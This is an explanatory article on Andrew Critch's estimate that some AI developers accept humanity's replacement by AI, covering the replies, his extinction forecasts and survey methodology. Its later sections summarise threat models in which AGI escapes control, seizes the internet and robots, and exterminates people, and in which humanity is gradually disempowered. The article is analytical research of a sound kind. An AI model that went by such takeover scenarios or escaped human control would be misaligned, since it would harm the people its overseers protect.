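# Andrew Critch's reports that some AI researchers accept humanity's replacement by AI, and the replies

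## What Critch reported, and in what words

Andrew Critch is a mathematician and AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He has said publicly that a noticeable minority of AI developers accept human extinction if AI takes humanity's place. In October 2024 he put that minority at more than 1% of developers and perhaps as high as 10%, and he named the attitude "successionism". His evidence is what colleagues have told him in conversation.

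People who worry about extinction from AI usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. Such systems might escape human control, or take over so much of the economy that nobody needs people or provides for them any longer. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critch's report is about people in the same line of work who do not share the signatories' assumption that extinction would be a disaster.

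Critch has spent most of his career on this risk. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he dated his concern to 2010, when the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng came to Berkeley and convinced him that AGI would arrive within their lifetimes. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, worked as an algorithmic trader at Jane Street, and in 2015 and 2016 did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. He was the first full-time employee of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and he co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants. His profile on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, says that he is chief executive of the company Encultured AI and works about one day a week for the Berkeley center. As a researcher and funder focused on extinction,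 he had reason to raise the subject with many colleagues, which presumably explains why he heard so many answers.

### A dispute over one name, late 2023

Almost a year before Critch published his estimate, readers of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter argued over whether he could fairly count Jürgen Schmidhuber among the researchers who accept humanity's replacement by AI. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for early work on neural networks, had advised people to see humanity as "a small stepping stone, not the last one" on the universe's path toward greater complexity, and to "be content with that little role in the grand scheme of things". In the comments on the issue *AI 40 a vision from Vitalik*, one reader complained that Critch had described these words as praise for human extinction.

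The reader objected that Schmidhuber had not mentioned extinction. People could survive in a world that also contained things more complex than themselves, the reader argued, and Schmidhuber had made the remark in a talk about AI doing science better than humans. Another reader said that Critch's interpretation needs two added premises: that whatever is smarter and more complex than humans will end up controlling the future, and that losing control will soon lead to human extinction. That reader found both premises plausible, and so thought the quotation did point toward extinction, but acknowledged that Schmidhuber might reject either one.

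Others cited more of Schmidhuber's remarks. He had predicted that future AIs would take about as much notice of people as people take of ants, but in an interview earlier in 2023 he had said that the AI arms race was nowhere near as great an existential threat as nuclear warheads. One commenter concluded that Schmidhuber did not seem to intend extinction as part of a plan, but also did not seem to care much about human survival compared with the goal of building something smarter than himself.

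The commenters had encountered a difficulty that affects any count of this kind. A person can be relaxed about humanity losing its place at the top and still expect people to survive. Whether that person counts as accepting extinction depends on whether the count uses their own forecast or that of a listener who thinks survival unlikely. Critch's later definition resolves this in principle, because it is based on what the person foresees, but it is harder to apply to a colleague who has only expressed indifference in casual conversation.

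### The estimate of October 2024

Critch gave his figures in two sentences of a long essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, which he posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote it to explain why he was putting most of his time into a healthcare start-up instead of working on safety with AI companies or governments.

Critch wrote that he had met "a surprising number of people" who seemed to be "okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He thought that "more than 1% of AI developers feel this way", and "maybe as high as 10%". He said he based this on personal experience from talking to "hundreds of colleagues in the field", and that many of them had conveyed to him that "humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and should be replaced by AI".

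Critch offered 1% as a floor and 10% as a possibility. He did not say how many conversations he had in mind, in which years they took place, what he had asked, or whether his colleagues built AI systems or studied their risks. If "hundreds" meant 300 people, the range would be three to thirty people, and only the upper part of that would normally be called "many".

Critch presented his extinction estimate as an experienced person's impression, and it reads as one. He did not describe his method as fully as he did for an essay on consciousness, for which he asked people to attend to whatever they meant by the word and to describe how it worked. When a reader doubted that essay's conclusions, Critch replied that he had spelled out his methodology for exactly such reasons, "to the extent that I had one".

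The two sentences also describe different attitudes. Someone who is okay with causing extinction for the sake of another goal might still be pleased to reach that goal without it. Someone who thinks humanity does not deserve to survive would have less reason to welcome a way of saving it. Critch gave percentages for the first attitude, but for the second he said only "many". To report that up to 10% of AI developers want humanity gone therefore goes beyond what he wrote.

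A little earlier in the essay, Critch gave a similar range that is easy to confuse with this one. He predicted that 1–10% of all humans would "gradually and willfully tolerate the dehumanization of the global economy". He meant that, once AGI exists, they would put up with one industry after another being automated until the economy no longer served people. He expected those who tolerated this to gain power from the process "until they themselves are also dead and replaced by AI systems".

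This is a forecast about the general public, mostly for the 2030s and after, while the estimate for developers describes one profession at the time of writing. In a world of roughly eight billion people, 1–10% is 80 to 800 million, nearly all of whom will never have built an AI system. Tolerating a trend is also a weaker position than being okay with causing extinction. Critch gave his encounters with developers as one reason for expecting the wider trend, so the forecast would lose some support if he had misjudged them, but an error in the forecast would not affect his estimate for developers.

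### What Critch means by successionism

Critch chose the word "for lack of a better term" and defined it more narrowly than it sounds. He first described it as accepting machines as a successor species that replaces humanity. He then added that accepting AI as one or more new species is not enough. A successionist must also foresee "that those species will lead to human extinction during our lifetimes" and accept that result.

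The definition requires both a prediction and an attitude. Someone who looks forward to artificial minds living alongside people is not a successionist, nor is someone who would be content for AI to replace humanity in ten thousand years. Critch makes the prediction, since he put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at around 85%, but he rejects the attitude. In the discussion under his essay, he said he is most motivated by raising the remaining 15% chance of survival, because the other futures "do not have me or my human friends or family" in them.

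Acceptance includes not only people who long for humanity's replacement, but also people who regret it but think it worthwhile, and people who have simply decided that it is not their problem. Critch listed six attitudes that can lead to successionism, and they cover this whole range.

Critch put egoism and tribalism first. A person who expects to die someday anyway, and who cares more about personal or group goals than about the effects on everyone else, has enough motive to use powerful machines at humanity's expense. He compared such people to tobacco companies that get rich by making others sick and to arms dealers who stoke conflicts for money. He put shortsightedness next, where someone pursues a near-term goal without considering whether humanity will survive once it is met. He compared this to oil executives who do nothing to acknowledge or prevent global warming.

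Critch's category is much wider than its name suggests, because neither attitude involves wanting AI to replace humanity. The tobacco executive does not want customers to die, and would sell them a harmless cigarette if it paid as well. An egoist at an AI company may have no opinion about successor species.

Shortsightedness also fits the definition badly because the definition requires that a person foresee extinction, and the executives in Critch's comparison will not even acknowledge the harm they do. Perhaps he meant the six attitudes only as ways of coming to successionism, which is how he introduced them. A few lines later, though, he remarked that successionist developers need not say "which kind" they are in order to work together, and there he treated the attitudes as kinds of successionism. The difference affects how many people count as successionists, since the number could be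 very large if it includes people who are careless about the long run, but will be much smaller if it includes only those who foresee extinction and accept it.

Misanthropy, by contrast, involves wanting humanity destroyed. Critch described people who regard humanity as harmful or evil because of what it has done to the environment, past cultures or other species, and who may want to punish it. He answered that utter destruction is far too great a penalty for discouraging humanity's past and future harms.

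The other three attitudes each begin from an attachment to something besides humanity, and Critch put the word "sacrificial" before all of them.

Sacrificial transhumanism is the view that humanity is worth giving up for a transhumanist future, in which technology takes minds and bodies beyond their biological limits. Critch does not object to people who want to enhance themselves or merge with machines, and thinks it may be fine and good for some. But he called the sacrifice of everyone else "unnecessarily disloyal to humanity".

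Sacrificial romanticism grows out of love affairs with AI systems, which Critch described as one of the fastest-growing uses of the technology. He thought such a relationship need not turn anyone against other people, but could strengthen an existing bias and make a person's own death, or everyone's, seem beautiful if it is for the sake of an artificial loved one. He considered a sacrifice on that scale almost surely unnecessary, but suspected that many people would find the idea appealing.

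Sacrificial "AI parentism" starts from the idea that AI systems are humanity's children. Because parents die and their children carry on, some people conclude that humanity dying out would be another change of generations. Critch replied that the comparison does not require humanity to die out, because people can develop AI without giving up their own existence.

His objections to these three views rest on loyalty and on the claim that the sacrifice is needless, not on a low opinion of machine minds. In another LessWrong post, Critch argued that chatbots have about half of the kinds of "consciousness" that people believe in. He said he was 90% confident that the large language models behind them have introspection, purposefulness and an awareness of their own awareness, among other traits.

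Critch also wrote in his essay that he had met people who hold the sacrificial forms of transhumanism and parentism. He said only that misanthropes exist, not that he had met any. He believed he had seen cases where AI romance fed a bias against humanity, which is a weaker claim than having met someone who would trade humanity for a chatbot. He illustrated egoism and shortsightedness with the comparisons to tobacco, arms and oil, but described no encounter with an AI developer who held either attitude. The colleagues who told him that humanity does not deserve to survive sound most like the misanthropes, although a transhumanist or an AI "parent" could say the same. He did not divide his 1–10% of developers among the six attitudes.

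## Why Critch thinks a small minority could decide the outcome

Critch thinks successionists could matter even if they are few and have different motives. He expects AGI to change the economy in a way that shifts power toward those who least mind doing without people. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he called this change "industrial dehumanization", and he considered it a more likely cause of extinction than an AI system escaping human control.

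### How automation could end in extinction

Critch sorts industries by whom they serve. His "machine economy" contains the industries needed to build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. His "human economy" contains those that serve people but not machines: healthcare, agriculture, education, entertainment and environmental stewardship. At present each depends on the other, because miners and truck drivers have to eat, and farms and hospitals need machinery.

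AGI would let machines do all the work of the machine economy. A mine could then supply a factory that builds robots to work in the mine, with no person taking part as a worker or a customer. Machines would no longer need farms and hospitals, which would still depend on machines. Critch expects the machine economy to flourish under intense competition while the human economy languishes.

Political power would probably follow economic power. Governments and companies have to keep people reasonably healthy and content as long as they rely on them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. Once they no longer do, people have little to bargain with, and the process can end badly for them even if nobody attacks them. Critch named pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as ways it could end.

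Critch and Tsimerman later turned a version of this into a story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which uses "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans. Jacob Tsimerman, then at the University of Toronto, is a mathematician and Fields Medalist (Quanta Magazine, *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026). In the story, robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and soon become the world's main producers and consumers. Stock indices stop tracking human prosperity. Landowners find that solar panels pay better than crops, and pollution in some regions rises to levels that poison people but do not affect machines. People protest, but robots outnumber them, and they lack the money and votes to win. Machines kill those who turn to violence, and most of the rest starve.

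### How a few percent could prevail

Most people would presumably object to dying out, and in the early years they would still have the votes and money to stop AI from replacing humanity. Critch expects the replacement to continue anyway, because he thinks the 1–10% who tolerate it will gain power as it goes on.

A minority whose wealth grows faster than everyone else's can become dominant quickly. If the people willing to automate everyone else away owned 5% of the world's capital, and their holdings grew by half each year relative to the rest, they would own most of it in a little over seven years. Critch gave no growth rates, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a head count at the start could be a poor guide to who holds power later.

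Successionists can work together without stating their motives, so a developer who wants a transhumanist future and one who only wants to get rich can push for the same product. Critch expects them to cover for one another and form temporary alliances as they steer economic activity, partly in the open and partly out of sight. If he is right, outsiders would have trouble telling a successionist project from an ordinary automation business.

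Much technical safety research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users want. Critch welcomes this work as protection against loss of control, but it would not solve this problem, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey someone who does not care whether humanity survives. He noted that such a person may not even care very much about their own survival, and if so, fear of the consequences would not restrain them.

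### The arithmetic of the 85% forecast

In October 2024, Critch put the chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2029 at 80%. He gave a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and go extinct, with 28 of those 35 percentage points for losing control before 2030 and everyone dying before 2040. He gave another 50% chance that people would survive AGI's arrival but go extinct after gradually ceding control to it, with 40 of those 50 points for ceding control between 2030 and 2040 and the last deaths coming between 2040 and 2050. His estimates add up to an 85% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of survival.

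The two figures do not overlap. Critch confirmed in the discussion of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* that if an AI system escaped control and then automated industry until everyone died, he would count that as loss of control. The 50 points therefore all fall within the 65% of cases in which humanity survives the arrival of AGI. Dividing 50 by 65 gives about 77%, so Critch thought humanity would have roughly a three-in-four chance of dying out later even if it survived that arrival.

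This largely explains his priorities. If engineers eliminated loss of control and the 77% stayed the same, humanity's chance of survival would rise only from 15% to 23%. Eliminating industrial dehumanization instead would raise it to 65%. Critch acknowledged that loss of control was the more imminent danger, but he thought far more people were already working on it.

These are Critch's personal forecasts, and he published no model that readers could use to derive the 35% or the 50%. He asked readers to treat the 85% total as something they could help to change. One LessWrong commenter agreed that the slower danger might be at least as serious as the faster one, but put lower probabilities on both. Critch stood by his view a month later on Doom Debates, a podcast about AI extinction. The description of the episode, *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), again gives his figure as 85% and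 industrial dehumanization as his most likely scenario.

### Critch's remedies, and why he chose healthcare

Critch favored regulation that would permit a broad range of AI uses but strictly forbid fully automated AI research, to guard against loss of control. He also wanted the whole world to permanently prioritize industries that serve people, to guard against industrial dehumanization. He called this aim "regulatory capture on the part of humanity". Regulatory capture normally means an industry gaining control of its regulators. Critch wanted people to have that kind of influence over the rules, as a special interest group competing with machines.

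Critch proposed social movements that celebrate humanity, government rules that require human involvement in industry, and businesses that strengthen the human economy. He expected these to reinforce one another, since a successful healthcare company would have its own reasons to lobby for the rules and support the movements. A commenter pointed out that the law already reserves certain tasks for qualified accountants, auditors, lawyers and doctors. The commenter suggested that governments could extend such requirements and make machines ineligible, though this would reduce economic growth somewhat.

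Critch focused on business partly because he thought others who worried about AI neglected it. He also believed products change minds more effectively than arguments. He said the release of GPT-4 as a product anyone could use had far more effect on AI policy than all the earlier reports and briefings about AGI.

Critch preferred healthcare among the human industries. It helps patients now, which he said he would find worthwhile even if humanity did not survive. It also gives developers practice in building AI that looks after people while respecting their autonomy and consent. He also thought it unlikely to worsen international tensions. If the United States or China developed much better medicine, the other would probably worry less than if its rival developed better weapons, or better education and entertainment, which can carry propaganda.

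His company, which does business as HealthcareAgents, collects patients' medical records, researches their questions and helps them prepare for doctor's appointments. Critch did not explain in detail how services like this would gain enough economic weight to protect people from the machine economy. One reader, looking back on the essay, remained unconvinced by the plan and said Critch had never fully argued for it.

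### Objections on LessWrong

The commenter RobertM asked why people would die from a slow industrial process in particular. RobertM thought that AI capable of causing extinction within a decade would also bring technology that greatly favors attackers over defenders. Even if the AI stayed under control, someone with that technology would probably kill everyone fairly quickly, deliberately or by accident.

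Critch agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely cause, but he thought his industrial scenario could last until 2050. This explains the difference in dates, but he did not say why a world with such dangerous technology would survive long enough for the slower process to finish. Part of the disagreement may be over labels, because Critch had included armed conflict among the ways industrial dehumanization could end.

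RobertM also asked how people could keep the rules in their favor without the economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch replied that they could not. He wrote that, almost by definition, people must keep some power over machines to survive. He wanted to preserve healthcare because people still have influence over it as its final consumers. But consumers have influence only while they have money to spend, and in his scenario most people's labor loses its value. He hoped that human industries would capture enough of the gains from AI within about five years to keep pace with machines, and he put humanity's chance of keeping enough power at about 15%.

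Another commenter expected AI-run industries to take all the resources, leaving nothing for healthcare even if people still ran it. A reader answered for Critch that he distinguished industries by whom they serve, and that AI might eventually run hospitals too. That clarifies the distinction, but an AI-run hospital would still have to compete with factories for land and electricity. A more general objection, in a further comment, was that machines are so much easier to multiply than people that anything specifically human will soon be tiny in comparison. People would then survive only if the machines, or those who controlled them, chose to share. Critch did not reply to either comment.

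He also did not answer a comment relevant to his claim about a small minority. The commenter wrote that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. These people might fail to agree that extinction was coming or on which policies would prevent it, but they probably would not lack the will to act. The commenter added that AI could help people reach agreement, and that a gradual process would give it years to do so. On this view, successionists could decide the outcome only if they kept the majority confused or blocked its response. Critch's remark about covert steering suggests that he expected something like this, but he gave no example.

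### Whether competition alone would be enough

Even a well-informed majority might find it hard to stop automating. A manufacturer that keeps its human workers may lose customers to one that replaces them, and a country that slows automation may fear a rival that speeds it up. This could happen even if everyone involved hoped humanity would survive. David Duvenaud, a co-author of a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", made a similar argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said that even if AI systems faithfully serve particular people or groups, civilization as a whole may head toward outcomes no one wants, and probably toward growth for its own sake.

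Critch gave successionists a larger role. In the LessWrong discussion, he attributed all of his additional 50% to industrial dehumanization "caused by successionism", with no separate share for competition among people who would regret the result. This is hard to test because he uses the word "successionism" loosely. If egoists and the shortsighted count as successionists, so do many ordinary competitors, and the claim that successionists drive the process is nearly true by definition. If only people who meet his formal definition count, competition could drive most of the process without them.

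Even under the narrower definition, successionists could prevent others from agreeing to stop. Competitors who dislike where they are heading have a reason to accept common limits, as rival countries sometimes do in arms control treaties. Someone who is content with extinction lacks that reason, and may lobby against the limits or secretly break them. A few percent could wreck an agreement that relies on everyone's good faith, but would have more trouble wrecking one that the majority can enforce.

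Critch's later publications put less emphasis on deliberate choice. In December 2024 Critch posted a passage cut from a 2018 draft about cognitive biases that contribute to extinction risk from AI. Someone can help cause extinction through biased judgment without having accepted it. The 2025 taxonomy does not use the word "successionism". Critch and Tsimerman classified possible omnicides by who intends to kill: states, institutions, individuals, AI systems or nobody. They did not assign probabilities to these cases.

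The wish for AI to replace humanity appears in their scenario about individuals. People practice atrocities in simulated worlds until open talk of destroying humanity becomes normal. Some come to want a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans, while others want revenge for past genocides, an end to suffering, or the feeling of absolute power. Small groups then rehearse an attack in simulation with AI assistants and carry it out. They resemble the misanthropes on Critch's earlier list, but they act as terrorists, whereas he had been concerned with developers and investors who shape an economy.

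A minority also decides the outcome in the scenario where AI systems intend to kill. Two AGI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots, and more than a few percent of people, though less than half, accept them as a government. This minority wins a world war with the machines' help. The AGI systems later build an economy that can run without people, then exterminate the survivors. Their human allies wanted to side with a rising power, and the story does not suggest that they foresaw extinction.

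The story of the solar panels and the starving protesters most resembles Critch's forecast of 2024. It belongs to the category in which nobody intends to kill. Many people in the story accept the deaths as an unavoidable side effect of industrial progress. Others help cause them by campaigning for robots' legal rights, because they believe society treats robots as slaves. A LessWrong commenter had told Critch in 2024 that his list of attitudes left out people like these, who support AI systems out of concern for their welfare. In this story, profit, resignation and sympathy for machines are enough to end humanity, even if no one wants AI to replace it.

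## How common the attitude is among AI researchers

Few people have publicly disputed Critch's range of 1–10%. Commenters on the LessWrong version of his essay disputed several of his other claims, but none questioned his estimate of the share of developers. No named researcher appears to have published a rebuttal elsewhere. This lack of dispute is weak evidence for the figures, since readers who worry about extinction may have found them believable, and anyone content with extinction had little reason to say so on that forum.

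Other people have reported hearing similar views, but they disagree about whether the attitude is influential or rare, in large part because they are counting different things.

### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

An engineer may think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and keep building it for the sake of the other 90%. There may be many such people, who accept extinction as a risk worth taking. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that many builders of these systems put the odds at 10% to 20%. His testimony is in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

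Some people defend the gamble openly. In an exchange on Olle Häggström's Substack newsletter, a commenter said they would "absolutely accept" a 1% risk for the potential gain and would seriously think about 20%. Another participant replied that most ordinary people would find this calculation crazy and that somebody should at least ask their permission, but admitted that this impression of ordinary people was anecdotal. The commenter thought a study would be interesting.

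Someone who accepts a 10% risk of extinction may still be horrified by extinction itself. Counting such people as "okay with" extinction could raise the total far above Critch's figure of 10%.

Accepting a peaceful, gradual succession is a separate attitude. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the AI industry, described two examples in a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours. At a conference workshop, a man told her that everyone there worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, but that he worried "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge. Another man, whom she called very influential in AI, said on a walk that he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other a thousand years from now than in what would happen to humans next year.

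Sun called such views "successionist-lite". Both men were relaxed about humans losing control, but in the passages she quoted, neither said that people should or would die out. Critch's definition would exclude them unless they also expected human extinction within our lifetimes. One commenter on Critch's essay, whose view is even harder to classify, expected a few technologically enhanced humans to keep pace with AI while everyone else became something like wards of the state. The commenter thought humanity could pursue that future without being sacrificed to it.

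A smaller group might think human extinction would be good. The colleagues who told Critch that humanity does not deserve to survive seem to belong to this group. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a machine learning method, at least accepts extinction, though he does not necessarily want it. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually.

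Finally, someone might work to bring extinction about. The closest example in the public accounts comes from Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), whose writer had met "honest extinctionists". They thought AGI would take over humanity's niche as the most intelligent species and that people "might as well accelerate into it", which sounds more like resignation than a plan. Some of them also said that "we" would have to improve somehow to survive. The writer took this to mean the same as dying out, though the extinctionists might not have agreed.

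Critch's percentage is for people who are okay with causing human extinction in pursuit of another goal, an attitude between accepting a risk of extinction and wanting it to happen. An estimate for any of the other attitudes could be much higher or lower without contradicting his.

### What other observers heard

Sun was best placed to compare researchers' views, because she had held long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies, some friends and others strangers, about their hopes and fears for AI in general. They agreed closely on some subjects. For example, almost none knew what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old about preparing for the future. She found no such agreement about humanity's replacement by AI, and she told Qureshi that she did not think accepting it was a majority or common belief in the labs.

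She heard the remarks that troubled her in casual conversation with prominent people in the wider AI world, who may or may not have worked at those companies. Her evidence therefore supports the claim that some influential people talk this way but most researchers do not. She did not say how many people she had interviewed or whether she had asked them all the question.

Sigal Samuel reached a more alarming conclusion in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), writing that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. In September 2025 she had attended an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so valuable that humanity could rightly hand the future to it. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that help shape US policy.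 The organizers let her in on condition that she name only the keynote speakers.

Samuel's clearest example was a researcher from a major AI company who sat beside her at drinks afterward. He said it would be okay if humans did not survive, because AI has learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in it. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." A biologist across the table wanted people to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make the transition. Others hoped to extend human life or upload their minds. A single percentage would group several of these attitudes together.

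A symposium on worthy successors is likely to attract people who favor one, so its audience is a poor guide to how common the attitude is. Not everyone who attended agreed, either. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Dan Faggella, who organized the event, told Carson he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. Faggella was presumably joking, but the joke depends on support for a successor being unusual elsewhere.

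Samuel also pointed to support for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that favors developing advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". But some of her evidence of support is slight. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media biography and invested in Verdon's company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me". People can want faster technology or joke about it without having considered whether humanity should survive it.

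David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, testified at the same parliamentary hearing as Aguirre. When a committee member asked what to make of companies that warn about their own products and build them anyway, Krueger listed several motives, including money and the belief that someone else would do it first. He added that some people want AI to replace humanity, which they see as the next step in evolution. According to the openparliament.ca transcript, he based this on "many public comments" by people in the industry and gave no number.

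Public comments are easier to check than Critch's private conversations, because others can look them up and argue over what they mean. But they come only from people willing to speak openly, who could be unusually confident or fond of attention.

Krueger's own history suggests that it used to be more common for AI researchers not to think about extinction. He had been worried about it since about 2012, and when he entered the field he asked what the experts thought, hoping they had good reasons not to worry. He found that "nobody was really thinking about it", and he said the subject was taboo for most of his career. An offhand answer from a researcher who has never thought about extinction could be mistaken for acceptance of it.

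Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, described talk of this kind at AI gatherings to the author David A. Price, who wrote about it in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025. Lanier has long criticized the idea that machines deserve the same standing as people, so he may notice such remarks more readily than others would. Even so, he thought that few people hold the belief, though he thought they have a great deal of influence. Price, who called them the "cheerful apocalyptics", also described theirs as a niche position.

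Secondhand accounts can blur the differences between these attitudes. In *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, a report on Price's essay, Landymore wrote that some AI leaders are pretty okay with humanity being "subjugated, replaced, or wiped out". A person might accept one of these outcomes and be appalled by another.

### What 30 people out of 300 would show

An example with invented numbers shows how much the way Critch met these people could matter. Suppose he discussed humanity's future with 300 colleagues and 30 of them said they would accept extinction.

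If the 300 were a random sample of AI developers and all of them spoke frankly, the true share would probably be between 7% and 13% (the 95% confidence interval). Talking to ten times as many people would narrow the range to about 9–11%.

Now suppose that people who hold the view are three times as likely as others to raise the subject with Critch. If he has 840 colleagues and the 30 who hold the view all raise it, then a third of the other 810, or 270 people, raise it too. He would hear the view in 30 of 300 conversations, or 10%, although only about 3.6% of his colleagues hold it.

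People might also hide the view, particularly from Critch, who has spent his career trying to prevent extinction. He heard it from 30 of his 300 colleagues. If half of those who held it kept quiet, the true number would be 60, or 20%.

Critch could also have misunderstood people. If one in twenty of those who did not hold the view made a dark joke or a vague remark that he took for acceptance, he would be wrong about roughly 14 of the 30.

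| Assumption | True share, if Critch heard the view from 30 of 300 |
|---|---|
| Random sample, everyone frank | about 7–13% |
| Holders three times as likely to raise the subject | about 3.6% |
| Half of the holders hide it | 20% |
| Holders three times as likely to raise it, and half hide it | about 7.7% |
| One in twenty of the others misunderstood | about 5% |

Selection and concealment are bigger problems here than chance error, and more conversations would not fix them. The two can partly cancel out, so a careless estimate might be nearly right by luck. Nobody knows how strong either effect was in Critch's case, or which way selection ran. Colleagues who disagreed with him may have sought him out to argue, or may have avoided the subject to spare his feelings.

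Misunderstandings distort an estimate most when the attitude is rare. If nobody held the view, a listener who misread one colleague in a hundred would still estimate that 1% held it. This error is less likely in Critch's case because he reported that many people had told him quite explicitly that AI should replace humanity, which is hard to mishear. His lower bound of 1% therefore looks fairly safe for the people he talked to, but extending it to all AI developers assumes that his acquaintances resemble the rest of the profession.

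### Common enough to matter, or mostly talk

The case for taking the attitude seriously holds even if few researchers share it. Several people with different interests have heard it expressed in different places, and Palladium published its essay almost a year before Critch gave his estimate, so the reports did not start with him. Sutton has defended the view under his own name, which has done some harm to his reputation. If the subject is as taboo as Samuel found it, others probably hold the view without saying so.

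The number of people who can build the most advanced AI is also small. Sun argued that their personal beliefs therefore have unusual influence, and that even a few prominent people can delay work on safety policy if they will not agree that humans should stay in control. This is a more modest claim than Critch's about a minority deciding the outcome.

However, these accounts are less independent than their number suggests. Several concern the same social world of conferences, parties and start-ups, where a few outspoken people could be the source of many of the stories. The reports since 2023 also don't show that the attitude is spreading, because journalists now ask about it more often as interest in AI has grown.

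Nearly everyone who has compared successionists with their colleagues considers them a minority, and the sceptical case starts from this fact. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a LessWrong essay about why such ideas spread, describes people who build AI as looking for a way to believe that they are on the right side of history and that the future will be good. According to the essay, many tell themselves that it is better if the good guys build AGI, or that the risk is not very high, and successionism is a "less common" way to reach that belief.

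Some of the talk may also be for effect. Sun described a habit of "vice signalling" in Silicon Valley, where "doomer" is about the lowest-status label and start-ups advertise that they will replace all human labor or help people "cheat on everything". Joking about monkeys may win more respect there than worrying about extinction. The researcher who was okay with human extinction "on the cosmic level" was speaking cheerfully over drinks, and might answer differently if asked whether his own children should die in 2040.

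That is a good reason not to read every remark as a considered belief, but a weaker reason to dismiss the people who make them. A developer who has stopped minding human extinction can act on that attitude just by staying in the same job and objecting less when a colleague wants to skip a safety test. A belief that began as a pose or an excuse could have the same effect.

The two sides may not disagree about how many researchers hold the view. "Niche", "small" and "less common" could all describe a share of 1–10%. In a company with 2,000 technical staff, 3% would be 60 people. Sun could interview dozens of staff there and reasonably call the view uncommon, even though Samuel could meet dozens who hold it.

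### Why there is no measured figure

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking a representative sample of AI researchers whether they would accept humanity's replacement by AI, or a poll of the general public that separates the four attitudes. Samuel thought the average person would probably find the symposium's answers repugnant. She is very likely right, but she did not base this on a poll. The polling Sun cited shows that the public likes the prospect of AI bringing medical and scientific advances, but it does not establish how people feel about being replaced.

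Surveys of AI researchers have instead asked how likely extinction is. In one from 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These answers don't show how many respondents would accept such an outcome. Critch thinks extinction is likely and is trying to prevent it, while a successionist could think it unlikely and be disappointed. The 13-point spread came from asking about the same danger in different ways. Wording could easily matter as much for a question about replacement, where the whole estimate is only a few percent.

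The signatures on the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Krueger says he initiated, are also weak evidence of how common the attitude is. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, and most of them presumably do not welcome extinction. But the non-signatories cannot be counted as successionists, because people had many reasons for not signing, such as thinking the risk remote or never having seen the statement.

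A useful survey would sample researchers from a list that does not depend on friendship or interest in the subject, such as people who have published at the main AI conferences. It would need separate questions about risking human extinction, about a gradual handover to AI in which people survive, and about everyone dying within the respondent's lifetime. It would also need a question about whether respondents intend their work to help bring any of this about, which they might not answer honestly.

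To ask about things people prefer to hide, pollsters can give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus the sensitive one. They ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to reveal their own answer. But the method is imprecise. If the totals typically vary by about one statement from person to person, a survey of 2,000 respondents would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way, nearly as wide as Critch's whole range.

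A direct, anonymous question would be more precise, but some people tick outrageous answers by mistake or for fun. If 2% of respondents did so, they could outnumber the real successionists. Follow-up questions would catch some of these mistaken or joking answers, for instance by asking whether respondents would answer the same way if their own family were among those who died.

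## What the report added to the argument over replacing humanity

Famous people had argued for years over whether AI should take humanity's place before Critch published his estimate. At Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk answered that he was pro-human. The blogger Scott Alexander recounted the quarrel in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), drawing on a news report. According to the journalist Garrison Lovely's Jacobin cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Page thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense".

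Sutton made his case openly. In a 2015 talk, he asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In July 2023, he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

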